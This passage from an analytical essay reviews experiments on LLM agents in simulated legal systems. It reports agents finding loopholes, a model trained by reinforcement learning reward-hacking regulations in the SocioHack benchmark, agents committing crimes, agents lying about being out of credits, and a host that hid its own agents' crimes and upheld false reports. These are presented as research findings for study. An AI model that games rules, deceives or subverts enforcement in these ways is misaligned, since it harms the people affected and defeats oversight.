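In the separate experiment, the town started with four laws, which Wang and colleagues don't print but say broadly covered the ways the firm might exploit its workers. Welfare rose faster than under the empty code, and they suggest the laws may have helped by giving the firm guidance about what it was allowed to do. They call the difference significant but report neither a statistical test nor an average, so it is hard to say whether four laws did more for the workers than three.

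More law did not always mean less protest. Workers protested 5.67 times a run under both the fuller code and the empty code, twice as often as under the three basic laws. Wang and colleagues suggest that the law already guaranteed a minimum, so workers who wanted more had to look outside it. This is reasonable, since real unions also strike for more than the legal minimum. However, the three basic laws guaranteed a minimum too, and workers protested much less under them.

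Elsewhere, the researchers write that workers become more aggressive when they think the law is weak. Together, the two explanations predict protest both when the law is weak and when it is strong. Both could be true if protest is lowest somewhere in between, but then almost any count would fit. Chance could also explain the counts, because each average comes from only six runs and the researchers give no measure of spread for protests.

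### How much six runs can show

The same problem affects the welfare figures. We can check the gaps by comparing them with their standard errors. The standard error of a gap is the typical amount by which it would vary if somebody repeated the whole experiment. Suppose the ± figures are spreads between the six runs of each setting. The calculation for the no-law and empty-code towns is then

√(11.80²/6 + 7.21²/6) ≈ 5.6

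The gap between the two towns is 8.8 points, or about 1.6 standard errors. The other comparisons work in the same way:

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-code over no-law | 8.8 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Basic-law over empty-code | 7.2 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Basic-law over no-law | 16.0 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

With so few runs, researchers would usually want a gap of at least 2.2 or 2.3 standard errors before ruling out chance. Only the gap between having no legal system and having three basic laws is that large. So there is fairly good evidence that workers in this town do better with a court, a legislator and some labour laws than with none of them. The evidence that an empty code is better than no legal system, or worse than a code with three laws, is suggestive at best.

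Wang and colleagues do not make clear what the spread measures. It might be the spread between individual workers or include changes over time, in which case the averages of whole runs would vary no more than the ± figures, and probably less, so the gaps would be at least as convincing as in the table. The 18 workers in each setting are still not independent cases, because the three workers in a town face the same firm and react to each other's strikes.

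A smaller correction goes the other way. The researchers seem to have calculated their standard deviations by dividing by the number of runs, whereas the usual estimate from a sample divides by one less. The evidence is the firm's lawsuits in the empty-code town, which averaged 0.83 over six runs with a standard deviation of 1.07. That average means five lawsuits in total, and no way of distributing five lawsuits over six runs gives 1.07 under the usual formula. Dividing by the number of runs does give 1.07 if three runs had no lawsuits, two had one and one had three. If Wang and colleagues calculated the standard deviations for welfare the same way, the two smaller gaps shrink to about 1.4 and 1.6 standard errors, and the largest to 2.6.

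The empty-code towns have a court and a legislator and the no-law towns have neither, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the court from the effect of the laws. The empty-code and basic-law towns are meant to differ only in their starting laws, but their averages come from different experiments, in which each town was the baseline for testing something else. When the researchers tested starting laws against an empty code, they used the four broader laws.

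If the true gaps are about as large as the measured ones, increasing the number of runs to around twenty per setting would give about a four-in-five chance of detecting each gap. This should be feasible, since a run needs only eight decisions by the firm and 24 by the workers, plus the rulings and the work of the Game Master and the legislator.

### Whether the empty-code town would catch up

Four months is too short to show whether the starting laws give a lasting advantage or only an early one. By the end of April, the empty-code town's laws might be as good as the basic code, or better suited to what this firm does. Its workers would still score lower, because their savings would lack the pay they lost in January and February. The legislator in the basic-law town also keeps working, so the code that the empty-code town has to match may be improving too.

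Extending the run would create a new problem, because the index stops counting savings above 18,000. A worker who stays on the opening terms reaches that amount towards the end of the fifth month. From then on, differences in savings would begin to disappear from the scores, and the two towns would appear to converge even if one still had much worse laws. A better test would compare wages, hours and safety spending in the two towns on the same date. The program already tracks all three, because it lists them in every worker's prompt.

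## How loopholes and weak courts undo the rules

A minimum wage law helps a worker only if it covers what the firm is doing and a court will apply it. In the simulated town, the firm kept finding ways to save money that no law covered. In several further experiments, the researchers also made the court corrupt, biased or expensive to use.

### The firm's next move

Wang and colleagues describe a "cat-and-mouse" pattern. The firm finds a way to raise its profit, such as lowering wages or spending less on safety. The workers sue, and the legislator writes a law or increases a fine. The firm then recalculates its risks and moves on to something the legal code doesn't cover. Real regulators know this pattern well. American payday lenders, for example, partnered first with out-of-state banks, then with national banks and later with Native American tribes, each time to claim immunity from state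 supervision.

The published results don't include a turn-by-turn record of the firm finding loopholes and the legislator closing them, so this example is invented, using the town's numbers. In January, the firm cuts the hourly wage from 30 to 24 and saves 2,880 across the three workers. At the end of the month, the legislator sets a minimum wage of 30. In February, the firm pays 30 again but stops all safety spending, which saves it 500. The legislator then sets a minimum for safety spending, so in March the firm has to look for another way to cut costs.

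The firm starts with its most profitable move, so each move gains it less than the one before, but the harm to the workers doesn't have to shrink too. By the end of January, the wage cut has lowered each worker's welfare index by 4.3 points, including the lost savings. Ending safety spending lowers the index by 12.5 points for as long as the firm spends nothing on safety. So the first law reduces the firm's gain to about a sixth, but for a month the workers' index is lowered about three times as much as it was by the wage cut.

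Loopholes take longer to close because the town's judge is instructed to follow the wording of the law. Suppose the firm pays the legal wage of 30 an hour but charges each worker 6 an hour to use tools. This is a loophole in the strict sense, since it follows the wording of the wage law but defeats its purpose. A human judge might well treat the charge as a wage cut, but the town's judge would have to acquit the firm if the law mentions only the hourly wage. The loophole then stays open until the legislator next meets.

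Wang and colleagues write that they "surprisingly" reproduced the cat-and-mouse pattern, but it results largely from their prompts. The firm must maximise profit and may act unethically, and the legislator's instructions include looking for acquittals that "feel like loopholes". They did not specify which gaps the firm would find, in what order, or whether it would ever run out.

### A wage of 29.50

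Some of the firm's moves were ordinary breaches of the law. In the town with the fuller code, Wang and colleagues noticed that the firm tested the workers' reactions with small acts of exploitation. In their example, the firm pays 29.50 an hour when the legal minimum is 30, and returns to the legal wage when the workers sue. Over an 80-hour turn, each worker loses 40, less than 2% of the pay due.

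That town's laws are unpublished, but the wage law from the basic-law setting shows how much can depend on a few words. Its penalty of "200% of the total wages owed" is ambiguous.

| | Missing wages only | All wages due |
|---|---|---|
| "Total wages owed" to one worker | 40 | 2,400 |
| Fine | 80 | 4,800 |
| Compensation | 40 | 40 |
| **Cost to the firm of one lawsuit** | **120** | **4,840** |
| Firm's saving from underpaying all three | 120 | 120 |

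If the judge counts only the missing wages, one lawsuit per turn cancels the firm's saving, whatever the size of the wage cut. But the worker has more reason to sue over a larger cut, since winning brings 40 at a wage of 29.50 and 480 at a wage of 24. The firm therefore has a reason to keep each cut too small to be worth suing over.

If the judge counts all the wages due, a small breach is a bad bet, because the firm loses money if anyone sues more often than about once in forty turns. But the fine is 4,800 whether the firm pays 29.50 or 20, so it does little to discourage a firm from making a small breach larger. A lawsuit costs the firm forty times what it saves by paying 29.50, but only 2.3 times what it saves by paying 20.

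The workers in the example did sue over 40 units, presumably because suing normally cost them nothing. Wang and colleagues add that such lawsuits help the law develop by giving the legislator evidence. They don't report how often the firm tried this or got away with it.

### Whether the rules ever settle

The chase may end, since welfare in the empty-code town eventually stabilised. In the abstract of the July 2026 version, Wang and colleagues write cautiously that an adaptive legal system "can mitigate" the cat-and-mouse dynamics.

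The run is too short to show much more than that. If the first laws take effect in February, the firm makes only six moves under any law, and laws passed at the end of March apply to only the last two. The firm may not have had time to find the next gap.

A larger experiment found no such stability. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied models trained against a set of regulations using reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Models often learn to raise the score in ways the designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu and colleagues suspected that regulations can be exploited in the same way, because they also specify measurable outcomes and leave much of their purpose unstated.

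Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated regulatory settings. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that authorities had added to close known gaps. The other 40 are invented. The model read the rules and a description of what earned points, then wrote a plan, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model worked out the consequences and the score. Whenever a plan exploited a gap, the program added a rule to close it, and training continued under the expanded rules.

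After ten rounds of training, the model had found 61% of the gaps that authorities had closed by amending the 32 real regulations, and 91% of its strategies matched one of those amendments. Another language model judged the matches and agreed with human annotators on 93 of a sample of 100, so the figures are probably about right.

Without any training, the same model still found 54% of the historical gaps in the same number of attempts. In the 20 settings in fictional worlds, it did better than the trained model, with 61% against 52%. The model seems to have largely had the ability to find loopholes already, and training mainly helped it find more of them in the real regulations after the easy ones were closed.

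Liu and colleagues then extended the training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the historical settings. The model found between 12 and 65 different loopholes per setting, and the total was still growing at the end. Many of the new rules banned the visible form of a strategy but left the underlying weakness in place, so later strategies could comply with the wording and still exploit it. The researchers conclude that repeated discovery and patching do not converge on a set of rules without loopholes.

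Patching seems to have made loopholes less rewarding without ending the search for them. The highest scores came early in most of the five settings, and in four of the five no strategy passed the checks in the last round, though a single round is weak evidence.

Larger penalties did not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to twenty, which delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many of the historical gaps the model eventually found. A higher fine can deter an act that a law covers, but it has much less effect on an act that complies with the law's wording. In the firm-and-workers town, higher fines should therefore help deter a wage of 29.50 but do little to prevent a charge for tools.

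The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues measured workers' welfare, while Liu and colleagues counted loopholes. Welfare could hold steady in a town where a firm finds a new loophole every month, as long as the new loopholes are minor.

The experiments also put very different pressure on the rules:

- **Number of attempts.** The firm makes eight moves in a run, and its model never changes. The model in SocioHack made 60 attempts per setting, or about 600 in the long runs, and training reinforced whatever scored well.
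- **Freedom to break the law.** The firm may break a law if the fine is worth paying. In SocioHack, a plan that violated one of the added rules earned nothing, so the model could only gain by finding something the rules still allowed.
- **Room for new moves.** The town's program tracks little besides pay, hours and safety spending. Once each has a legal limit, the firm has few ways left to gain. Liu and colleagues found that discoveries levelled off sooner in their invented settings, where most of the weakness lies in a planted gap, than in real regulations with many interacting parts. The town is closer to the invented settings.
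- **How gaps close.** SocioHack's program added a new rule after every round. In the town, somebody has to sue first, and then everyone waits for the end of the month.

The last difference should have made the town slower to settle. The town settled anyway, which suggests that the firm had few moves and little room to maneuver. This is weak evidence that the legislator wrote especially good laws.

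SocioHack is limited because real legislatures can rewrite a regulation from scratch instead of adding exceptions forever, and real loopholes take time and money to use. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism and do not estimate real economic damage. They also suggest running such a search on a draft law before it takes effect, with human experts checking the output. The legislator in the town couldn't do this because its prompt forbids it from legislating on hypothetical issues.

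### A court that leans towards the firm

A law without gaps still fails if the court won't apply it. The table gives the average counts per run, out of 24 worker actions, that Wang and colleagues report for their experiments on weak and biased institutions. It includes the two neutral towns for comparison.

| Setting | Protests | Normal work | Workers' lawsuits | Firm's lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
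| **Empty code at the start** | | | | |
| Neutral institutions | 5.67 | 13 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Corruption | 5.66 | 15 | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| Institutions favour the firm | 2 | 19.4 | 3 | 6.8 |
| Institutions favour the workers | 3.8 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 0.2 |
| Workers distrust the law | 5.4 | 8.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Workers trust the law | 2 | 13 | 9.2 | 0 |
| **Three laws at the start** | | | | |
| Suing is free | 2.83 | 14.17 | 5.5 | 1.83 |
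| Suing is expensive | 0.33 | 19 | 5.83 | 0 |

In the corruption runs, where each decision in the workers' favour had a 0.7 probability of being reversed, welfare was about the same as in the neutral town for the first month and then fell below that level. The firm exploited the workers more aggressively from the beginning, and eventually lengthened their hours and cut safety spending with legal backing.

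The researchers write that judges "consistently" ruled for the firm, which may sound odd when 30% of the workers' victories should have survived. But corruption affects a worker twice, because under an empty code the protective law has to get through before anyone can sue under it. Suppose the legislator tries to pass a minimum wage at every monthly meeting until one exists, and the judge would always apply it. The chance that a worker wins a wage case is then:

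- **February:** 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%
- **March:** (1 − 0.7²) × 0.3 ≈ 15%
- **April:** (1 − 0.7³) × 0.3 ≈ 20%

Even these figures are optimistic, since a flipped decision can produce a law that favours the firm, not just block one. A worker who sued once a month would lose every case in about six runs out of ten.

Workers filed about half as many lawsuits as in the neutral town, and the firm filed about five times as many. By the same check used for the welfare figures, the increase in the firm's lawsuits is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in the workers' lawsuits is only about two standard errors, which is suggestive.

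The firm's prompt has a passage about corruption, which probably explains why the firm was aggressive before any judge had ruled. The workers' prompt has no such passage, so if they really did sue less, it was most likely because they kept losing. The fall in their lawsuits is therefore the more interesting result, even though the numbers behind it are weaker.

Wang and colleagues counted about as many worker protests per run under corruption (5.66) as without it (5.67), although they also write that the workers resorted to protest and sabotage as exploitation got worse. Under corruption, workers may have protested later in the run or for different reasons, but overall they seem to have replaced some of their lawsuits with ordinary work.

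In a related experiment, the researchers openly biased the court and the legislature towards one side. The averages come out in fifths, so there were apparently five runs per version instead of six. Welfare rose faster when the institutions favoured the workers. Those workers sued 12.8 times per run, more than half of their actions, compared with 3 times when the institutions favoured the firm. This gap is far too large to be chance, but part of it may come from the workers' prompt, which possibly called for lawsuits.

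The researchers conclude that workers with legal protection strike and sue more. This is clearly right for lawsuits, but for strikes it depends on the comparison. Workers protested 3.8 times when institutions favored them, 2 times when institutions were against them, and 5.67 times when institutions were neutral.

The two experiments are also hard to reconcile. The law is against the workers both in the corruption runs and in the runs with institutions that openly favour the firm, yet they protested almost three times as often under corruption. Under the institutions that favour the firm, workers spent about four fifths of their actions on normal work, which doesn't fit the researchers' claim that a weak law makes workers more aggressive.

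### The price of a lawsuit

A fair court can also be too expensive to use. In the experiment on litigation costs, a worker who sued paid a fee of 200 and lost up to a turn's pay.

This changes which breaches are worth a lawsuit. Suppose the firm underpays a worker for one turn, and the worker spends the next turn suing. At an hourly wage of w, the worker recovers 80 × (30 − w) and gives up 200 + 80 × w. The worker comes out ahead only if the wage is below 13.75. At 29.50, the worker would give up 2,560 to recover 40.

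A lawsuit can still pay off if it forces the firm to restore the wage. At 24 an hour, suing costs the worker 2,120 and brings in 480 at once, plus 480 for each later turn at the legal wage. The worker comes out ahead after four such turns, which is half the run. A worker who waits until March to sue over this wage loses money even if they win.

The workers sued 5.83 times per run when suing was expensive and 5.5 times when it was free, although Wang and colleagues write that the cost is a significant deterrent. The researchers point out that the workers did more normal work when suing was expensive, 19 actions compared with about 14, but a drop in lawsuits can't explain this. Protests almost disappeared, falling from 2.83 to 0.33. Perhaps workers who had already lost a turn's pay to a lawsuit couldn't afford to lose another to a strike.

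Average welfare was 69.63 with expensive lawsuits and 74.72 with free ones. The gap of 5.1 points is only about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. If the gap is real, lawsuit costs and changes in pay could explain almost all of it without deterrence. Each worker filed about 1.9 lawsuits, and at 2,600 each (the fee plus a turn's pay at the opening wage) these would lower the index by 8.0 points. Fewer protests would add back 3.1 points in pay, leaving a net loss of 4.8 points.

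On this estimate, the workers kept suing even though they lost pay by doing so. The estimate assumes that suing always cost a full turn's pay, which may be wrong. Lawsuits, protests and normal work add up to slightly more than the 24 available actions, so a few workers who sued may also have counted as working.

Wang and colleagues suggest financial support for people who sue. In this town, that would help mainly by making the same lawsuits cheaper for workers, since there is no sign that they were filing fewer. Making a guilty firm pay the worker's costs would have a similar effect and also make paying a wage of 29.50 much riskier for the firm.

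### Workers who expect to lose

The last experiment kept the institutions neutral and changed only what the workers thought of them. Some workers started with a positive view of the law, while others believed that it cannot protect the weak, that procedures drag on and that companies always win. The trusting workers sued 9.2 times per run, while the distrustful ones never sued. Welfare also rose faster among the trusting workers.

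The zero is very weak evidence about courts, because an agent that reads that lawsuits are useless and then doesn't sue may only be following its prompt. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the zero, in a note to their table, to the very negative view they gave the workers. The ordinary empty-code town is better evidence of how trust develops, because its workers turned from lawsuits to protest without being told what to think of the court.

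The researchers also write that workers without trust turned to more radical actions, such as protest. These workers protested 5.4 times, compared with 2 times for trusting workers and 5.67 for workers with no assigned opinion. So distrust didn't add to protest, though trust may have reduced it. About ten of the distrustful workers' 24 actions are missing from the table. They might have been negotiations, which the table lists only for the no-law town.

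With a neutral court, the firm sued 4.8 times per run when the workers distrusted the law and never when they trusted it. Under corruption, it sued slightly less, 4.33 times. Wang and colleagues interpret the lawsuits under corruption as a sign that firms use a corrupt legal system to suppress workers. This may be true, but the firm evidently didn't need a corrupt court to start suing. In all six settings with an empty code, it sued often when the workers sued little, and rarely when they sued a lot.

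If the workers never sue, the legislator's monthly summary of lawsuits contains only the firm's complaints, and even a fair legislator could end up writing laws against strikes and sabotage but none about wages. The workers' distrust would then have helped create the one-sided law they expected. Wang and colleagues don't report which laws these runs produced, so we can't tell whether this happened.

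## Whether sanctions change what agents do

The firm in the simulated town has a reason to care about fines because its prompt tells it to increase its capital. An agent with a different goal might not care, however reliably a court punished it. Two projects from 2026 are relevant: a town in which nobody enforced the rules, and a version that other researchers rebuilt with enforcement.

### Prevention and deterrence

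Prevention, or regimentation, stops a forbidden act from taking effect. Deterrence lets the act go through and punishes the agent afterwards, in the hope that this agent, or others who know about the punishment, will choose differently next time.

Prevention works whatever the agent wants, but deterrence depends on three conditions. The agent must remember the sanction, so the sanction has to appear in its prompt, for example as a log entry or a lower balance. The agent must also have a reason to avoid the sanction, which for an LLM agent mostly means that its prompt gives it a goal that the sanction sets back. Finally, both must affect the agent's next choice. An agent could read that it lost credits for stealing, have the goal of keeping credits, and steal again because it doesn't connect the loss with its current choice.

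The firm probably meets all three conditions, because its prompt includes its capital and an instruction to weigh the reward of an illegal act against the risk.

### A police station without police

In *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at the company Emergence AI ran five towns, each with ten AI agents, for 15 days from the same start. Four towns each ran on a single language model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Each town had more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station, and each agent had a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and they died if they ran out of energy.

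The town starts with a constitution of five short articles, which the agents can amend by a 70% vote. In Hart's terms, it has a rule of recognition and a rule of change, but no working rule of adjudication. Agents could file complaints at the police station, but Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, point out that complaints had no effect and no crime was punished. Emergence AI left out enforcement deliberately, because one of its questions was how far agents keep shared rules without it.

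Violence, theft and arson don't appear in the five articles. The bans on them are in the agents' prompts and in the descriptions of the actions agents can take. Agents read in their prompts that they can regain Influence, one of their needs, by asserting "social dominance" through punching or intimidating others, but also that physical violence is criminal.

The crime figures in the table come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own web report, and most of the rest come from the paper.

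| Model | Crimes | Agents who died | Votes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 332 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 0 | Moderate number | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 10, within about 4 days | Few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 10, within 7 days | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 (237 in the paper) | 7 | Many | 15 |

The company's two accounts also differ on which town voted most. It is the Claude town in the web report and the mixed town in the paper.

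Comparison with the other towns suggests that lawlessness did not cause the deaths in the Grok town. The Gemini town had about as many crimes per day, roughly 46, and nobody died there. Everybody died in the GPT-5-mini town, which had almost no crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who studied the published logs, think the deaths came from lack of energy.

They also caution against relying on one run per model, because runs with the same rules can differ greatly. Emergence AI writes that it ran each town several times and saw a consistent overall pattern, but that its figures come from one representative run. The broad contrast between the towns may therefore be reliable, but the figures don't show how much the number of crimes varies between runs. Akkil and colleagues themselves make no causal claims about the models, and note that they used cheaper versions instead of each company's best.

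Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) reports another doubtful explanation, the researchers' view that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But in the Grok town, two agents were punching each other within hours of the start. One was Anchor, the conflict mediator, whose role description includes the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontations as a suggested means.

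The Claude town shows that agents can avoid violence, theft and arson for 15 days without any threat of punishment. Training is the most likely reason, since all five towns started with the same rules. The Claude agents were less careful about honesty. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' messages against the credit records and found 18 cases, the most in any town, in which a Claude agent falsely claimed to have run out of credits, usually while begging for more.

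The mixed town also had something close to private punishment. Flora, a Gemini agent, kept burning buildings, and by day 10 it had twice burned the home of Kade, a Claude agent. That day Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, Kade's only crimes in more than 4,000 actions. In the threat, Kade mentioned the public library and 27 burned buildings as well as its own home, so it was not only avenging a private loss. This didn't stop Flora, which burned twelve buildings on day 12.

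The agents could impose one severe sanction by voting at the town hall to remove an agent permanently. Emergence AI reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. The company presents this as a voluntary exit, not a punishment.

### Adding punishment to the town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues could not get the program behind Emergence World, so they rebuilt the town from its published prompts, role descriptions, constitution and logs. Their smaller version, CoordX World, has 39 possible actions instead of more than 120, and each run lasts two or three simulated days. They did four studies, totaling 79 runs, and registered their hypotheses before the main runs of each study.

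All the agents ran on the same Grok model, which was newer than the one in Emergence World. The researchers chose Grok as the hardest case because they considered its town the most violent, although by the company's figures the Gemini town was about as violent per day. They also designed the record system they were testing, so they had an interest in the result. They published all their logs, so others can check the work.

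From the second study on, a punch or an act of intimidation earned the offender 80 points of Influence, and agents with more Influence were paid more for work. The researchers used trial runs to set this reward so that a town without enforcement would have at least ten crimes a day. The amount of crime in these towns is therefore weak evidence of how often Grok agents would offend elsewhere, and only the comparisons between conditions are useful.

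In the prevention runs, the program refused all four criminal actions: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. The absence of crime in these runs shows that the program worked, but the agents' attempts are better evidence of how they behaved. In the first two studies, they made 124 attempts over eight runs, 109 of them by Anchor. In another run, which allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching, much as the firm switched methods when a law blocked one way of saving money.

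Prevention is also limited to actions that a program can recognise in advance. A false claim of poverty is sent as an ordinary message, so blocking the four criminal actions would not have stopped the lies in the Claude town.

In the deterrence runs, crimes took effect, but a victim or witness could report them, and the offender lost Influence as soon as a report was proven. The researchers compared two kinds of proof. With witness proof, the program accepted a true report with a fixed probability for each crime, taken from how often police in New South Wales start legal action. The probability was 48.6% for intimidation, for example, and 6.5% for arson. With record proof, every true report succeeded because the program checked it against a signed record of everything the agents had done.

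In the second study, agents could file reports only at the police station, and few went there. In the third, they could file them anywhere, and reports rose to about one for every three crimes.

| Five runs each | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine | Reports | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second study, three days** | | | | |
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Witness proof | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
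| Record proof | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Third study, two days** | | | | |
| Witness proof | 126 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Record proof | 107 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In the third study, 92% of reports were proven with the record and 42% with witnesses. The study's design largely determined both figures. Most crimes were intimidation, so witness proof was bound to succeed a little under half the time, and the three reports that failed under record proof matched no crime. The design did not determine whether more reliable punishment would change what the agents did.

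### The agent that kept offending

Sanctions did not change the behavior of Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the third study and committed 86% of the crimes. Across all sanctions, the median time until the punished agent's next crime was one simulated hour, which is one turn. In eight cases the punished agent committed no further crime, but seven of these sanctions came within two hours of the end of the run.

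Anchor committed 233 crimes in ten runs of 48 turns, or nearly one every two turns, so a gap of one hour before its next crime is about what one would expect if the sanctions had no effect either way. The short gap is therefore weak evidence of defiance. Comparing the gaps after punished crimes with the gaps after unpunished ones would be a better test.

The size of the punishment complicates the result. A proven report of intimidation cost the offender 210 points, against a gain of 80. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate the expected cost of one act of intimidation by multiplying this penalty by the chance of a report and the chance of proof:

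- **Record proof:** 0.33 × 1 × 210 ≈ 69 points
- **Witness proof:** 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34 points

Both are below 80, so crime was still profitable on average. Victims and witnesses would have had to report about 38% of crimes under record proof, or 78% under witness proof, to make intimidation unprofitable. An agent that calculated perfectly would also have continued, so Anchor's persistence doesn't by itself show that it ignored punishment.

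Better evidence comes from extra runs in which Influence no longer affected pay. If the agents had been offending for gain, crime should have fallen, but it fell in only three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three. An agent that doesn't respond to the reward for a crime is unlikely to respond to a fine in the same currency.

This is because Anchor's role description called for conflict. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Anchor's reasoning treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty. Anchor could read about the sanction, so it probably met the memory condition, but it had no reason to avoid the sanction because losing Influence did not set back its goal.

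The role description is only part of the explanation, because its effect depends on the model. An agent with the same description in the Claude town committed no crimes in 15 days. In the mixed town, the agent with this role ran on Gemini and committed three. The results therefore concern one role played by one model, and they may be weak evidence about a population in which many agents offend occasionally.

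Hyland-Wood and colleagues also write that offenders took revenge on the agents who reported them. In the second study, they counted 28 crimes against reporters under witness proof and 33 under record proof, 25 of them in a single run. These counts alone don't establish revenge. An offender choosing at random among nine possible victims would pick any given agent about one time in nine, and crimes against reporters were about a tenth of all crimes under witness proof and an eighth under record proof. To establish revenge, one would need to know whether agents suffered more crimes after they reported than before.

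### Whether punishment deterred the others

Punishing one agent can also deter those who see it. In the second study, the nine agents other than Anchor, the main offender, committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with witness proof and 9 with record proof. Deterrence seems to have worked well on everyone except Anchor.

The third study makes it less convincing that actual punishment held agents back. Its agents faced far more reports per crime, yet under witness proof the other nine committed 2.8 crimes a day. That is more than twice the rate under witness proof in the second study (1.2) and about the same as the rate there without any enforcement (2.6). If actual punishment had been holding them back, their crimes should have fallen as it became more common. Chance could explain much of this, because runs with identical rules varied widely. In the second study, the five runs with record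 proof had between 2 and 123 crimes each.

In both studies, the other nine agents did offend less under record proof than under witness proof. Hyland-Wood and colleagues are careful about the cause, because agents under record proof read in their prompt that a reported crime is "always proven", while those under witness proof read only that it may be. The agents may have responded to this wording rather than to events in the town. These nine received only 3 of the 57 sanctions in the third study, so they had little experience of punishment to learn from.

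Separating the two explanations would require a town where actual enforcement differs from what the prompt describes. If agents mainly respond to the prompt's description of punishment, they should hold back from breaking the law even where the courts do nothing, at least until they see in their own logs that offenses go unpunished.

### A sanction that is correct and still fails

For law, the result about Anchor matters more than the totals. The sanctions under record proof met every formal requirement: the rule was clear, the act was proven, and the right agent paid at once. Yet they failed to deter Anchor, which received nearly all of them. Counting guilty verdicts and fines can therefore show that a court works, but researchers have to compare what agents do before and after punishment to learn whether it influences them.

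People can be indifferent to punishment too, and legal systems imprison persistent offenders. Prison works partly by prevention, since it limits what prisoners can do whether or not they care about the sentence. Removing an agent from the town by vote would work the same way.

Another possibility is to punish the agent's owner. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organisations that run agents. An owner has money and a reputation to lose, and can also rewrite the instructions that ask for conflict, which the fines in these towns left unchanged.

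### When the enforcer cheats

In the fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations. In some runs, one organisation hosted the whole platform, refused crimes and judged reports. There were no crimes when the host was honest. When it cheated, it allowed crimes by its own agents and hid them. Anchor, one of its agents, committed 71. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed about crimes, but it upheld all 55 false reports against agents of the other two organisations, who were then punished. When each organisation checked the record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions.

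Victims kept reporting crimes and did not strike back, although the researchers had expected them to give up on reporting or retaliate. Agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. These agents attempted about as many crimes against the host's agents as they did under an honest host (5 compared with 6). Nobody proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although the town's rules allowed it.

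This contrasts with the firm-and-workers town, where workers filed about half as many lawsuits when the court was corrupt. The prompts may explain the difference. Every agent in the fourth study read that "a reported crime is proven from the record", and that line stayed in the prompt after the host made it false. An agent that trusts its prompt has good reason to keep reporting. The runs also lasted only two days, which left agents little time to notice a pattern of failed complaints and organise against the host.

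The host's own agents filed 15 of the 42 complaints. They had reason to complain, because more than half of Anchor's crimes were against members of its own organisation. The organisation's software did the cheating, and the agents did not take part.

### Other tests of punishment

Several other experiments summarised by Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that punishment sometimes works on LLM agents, but often less well than an arrangement that makes cheating impossible or pointless. In a simulated market with 18 agents, Ng and Shen (2026) found that a mediator who guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than either costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. In games where each player gains by letting the others down, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that contracts and mediation sustained cooperation far better than reputation or repeated play.

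Other evidence suggests that sanctions can change what agents do. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied a game in which agents decide how much to give to one another. They found that agents running on one model were better at sustaining cooperation when they could give up some of their own resources to punish others. In a separate experiment with single decisions, Wang and colleagues found less simulated crime when agents expected harsher punishment. These agents chose right after reading about the penalty, so they didn't need to remember a past sanction or connect it with a new situation.

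The kind of model also matters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) gave agents a choice between groups with and without a system of sanctions, in a game where everyone benefits from a common fund but each player does best by not paying in. Models that reason at length before answering often avoided the sanctions and lived off the others' contributions, while some models without this extra reasoning joined the group with sanctions and cooperated. Every agent in CoordX World ran on a model without extra reasoning. A reasoning model in Anchor's place might have taken the fines more seriously or worked out that, at those rates of reporting, intimidation was still worth the fines.

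## Whether agents build rule-making and enforcement for themselves

In the firm-and-workers town, Wang and colleagues supplied the court and the legislator, and in Emergence World the designers supplied a constitution and a procedure for amending it. A harder test is to leave these out and see whether the agents create them. Few experiments do this. Most give the agents a vote, a power to punish or a way to submit to someone stronger, so it matters which parts the designers supplied and which the agents added.

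### Nine agents and one ruler

Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a war of all against all and escape it by handing their authority to a single ruler. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether nine LLM agents would do the same. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because the agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models.

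Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Each day it could farm, trade, give something away or rob another agent. The victim of a robbery could fight back, with an uncertain result, or concede. Conceding made the robber the victim's permanent superior. The victim could then no longer refuse to be robbed by this superior, which was supposed to protect it from other agents. If the superior later conceded to a third agent, all its subordinates also came under that agent.

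In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single ruler. In the run that Dai and colleagues chart, this took 21 days. The table gives averages over 85 runs, most with changed settings.

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
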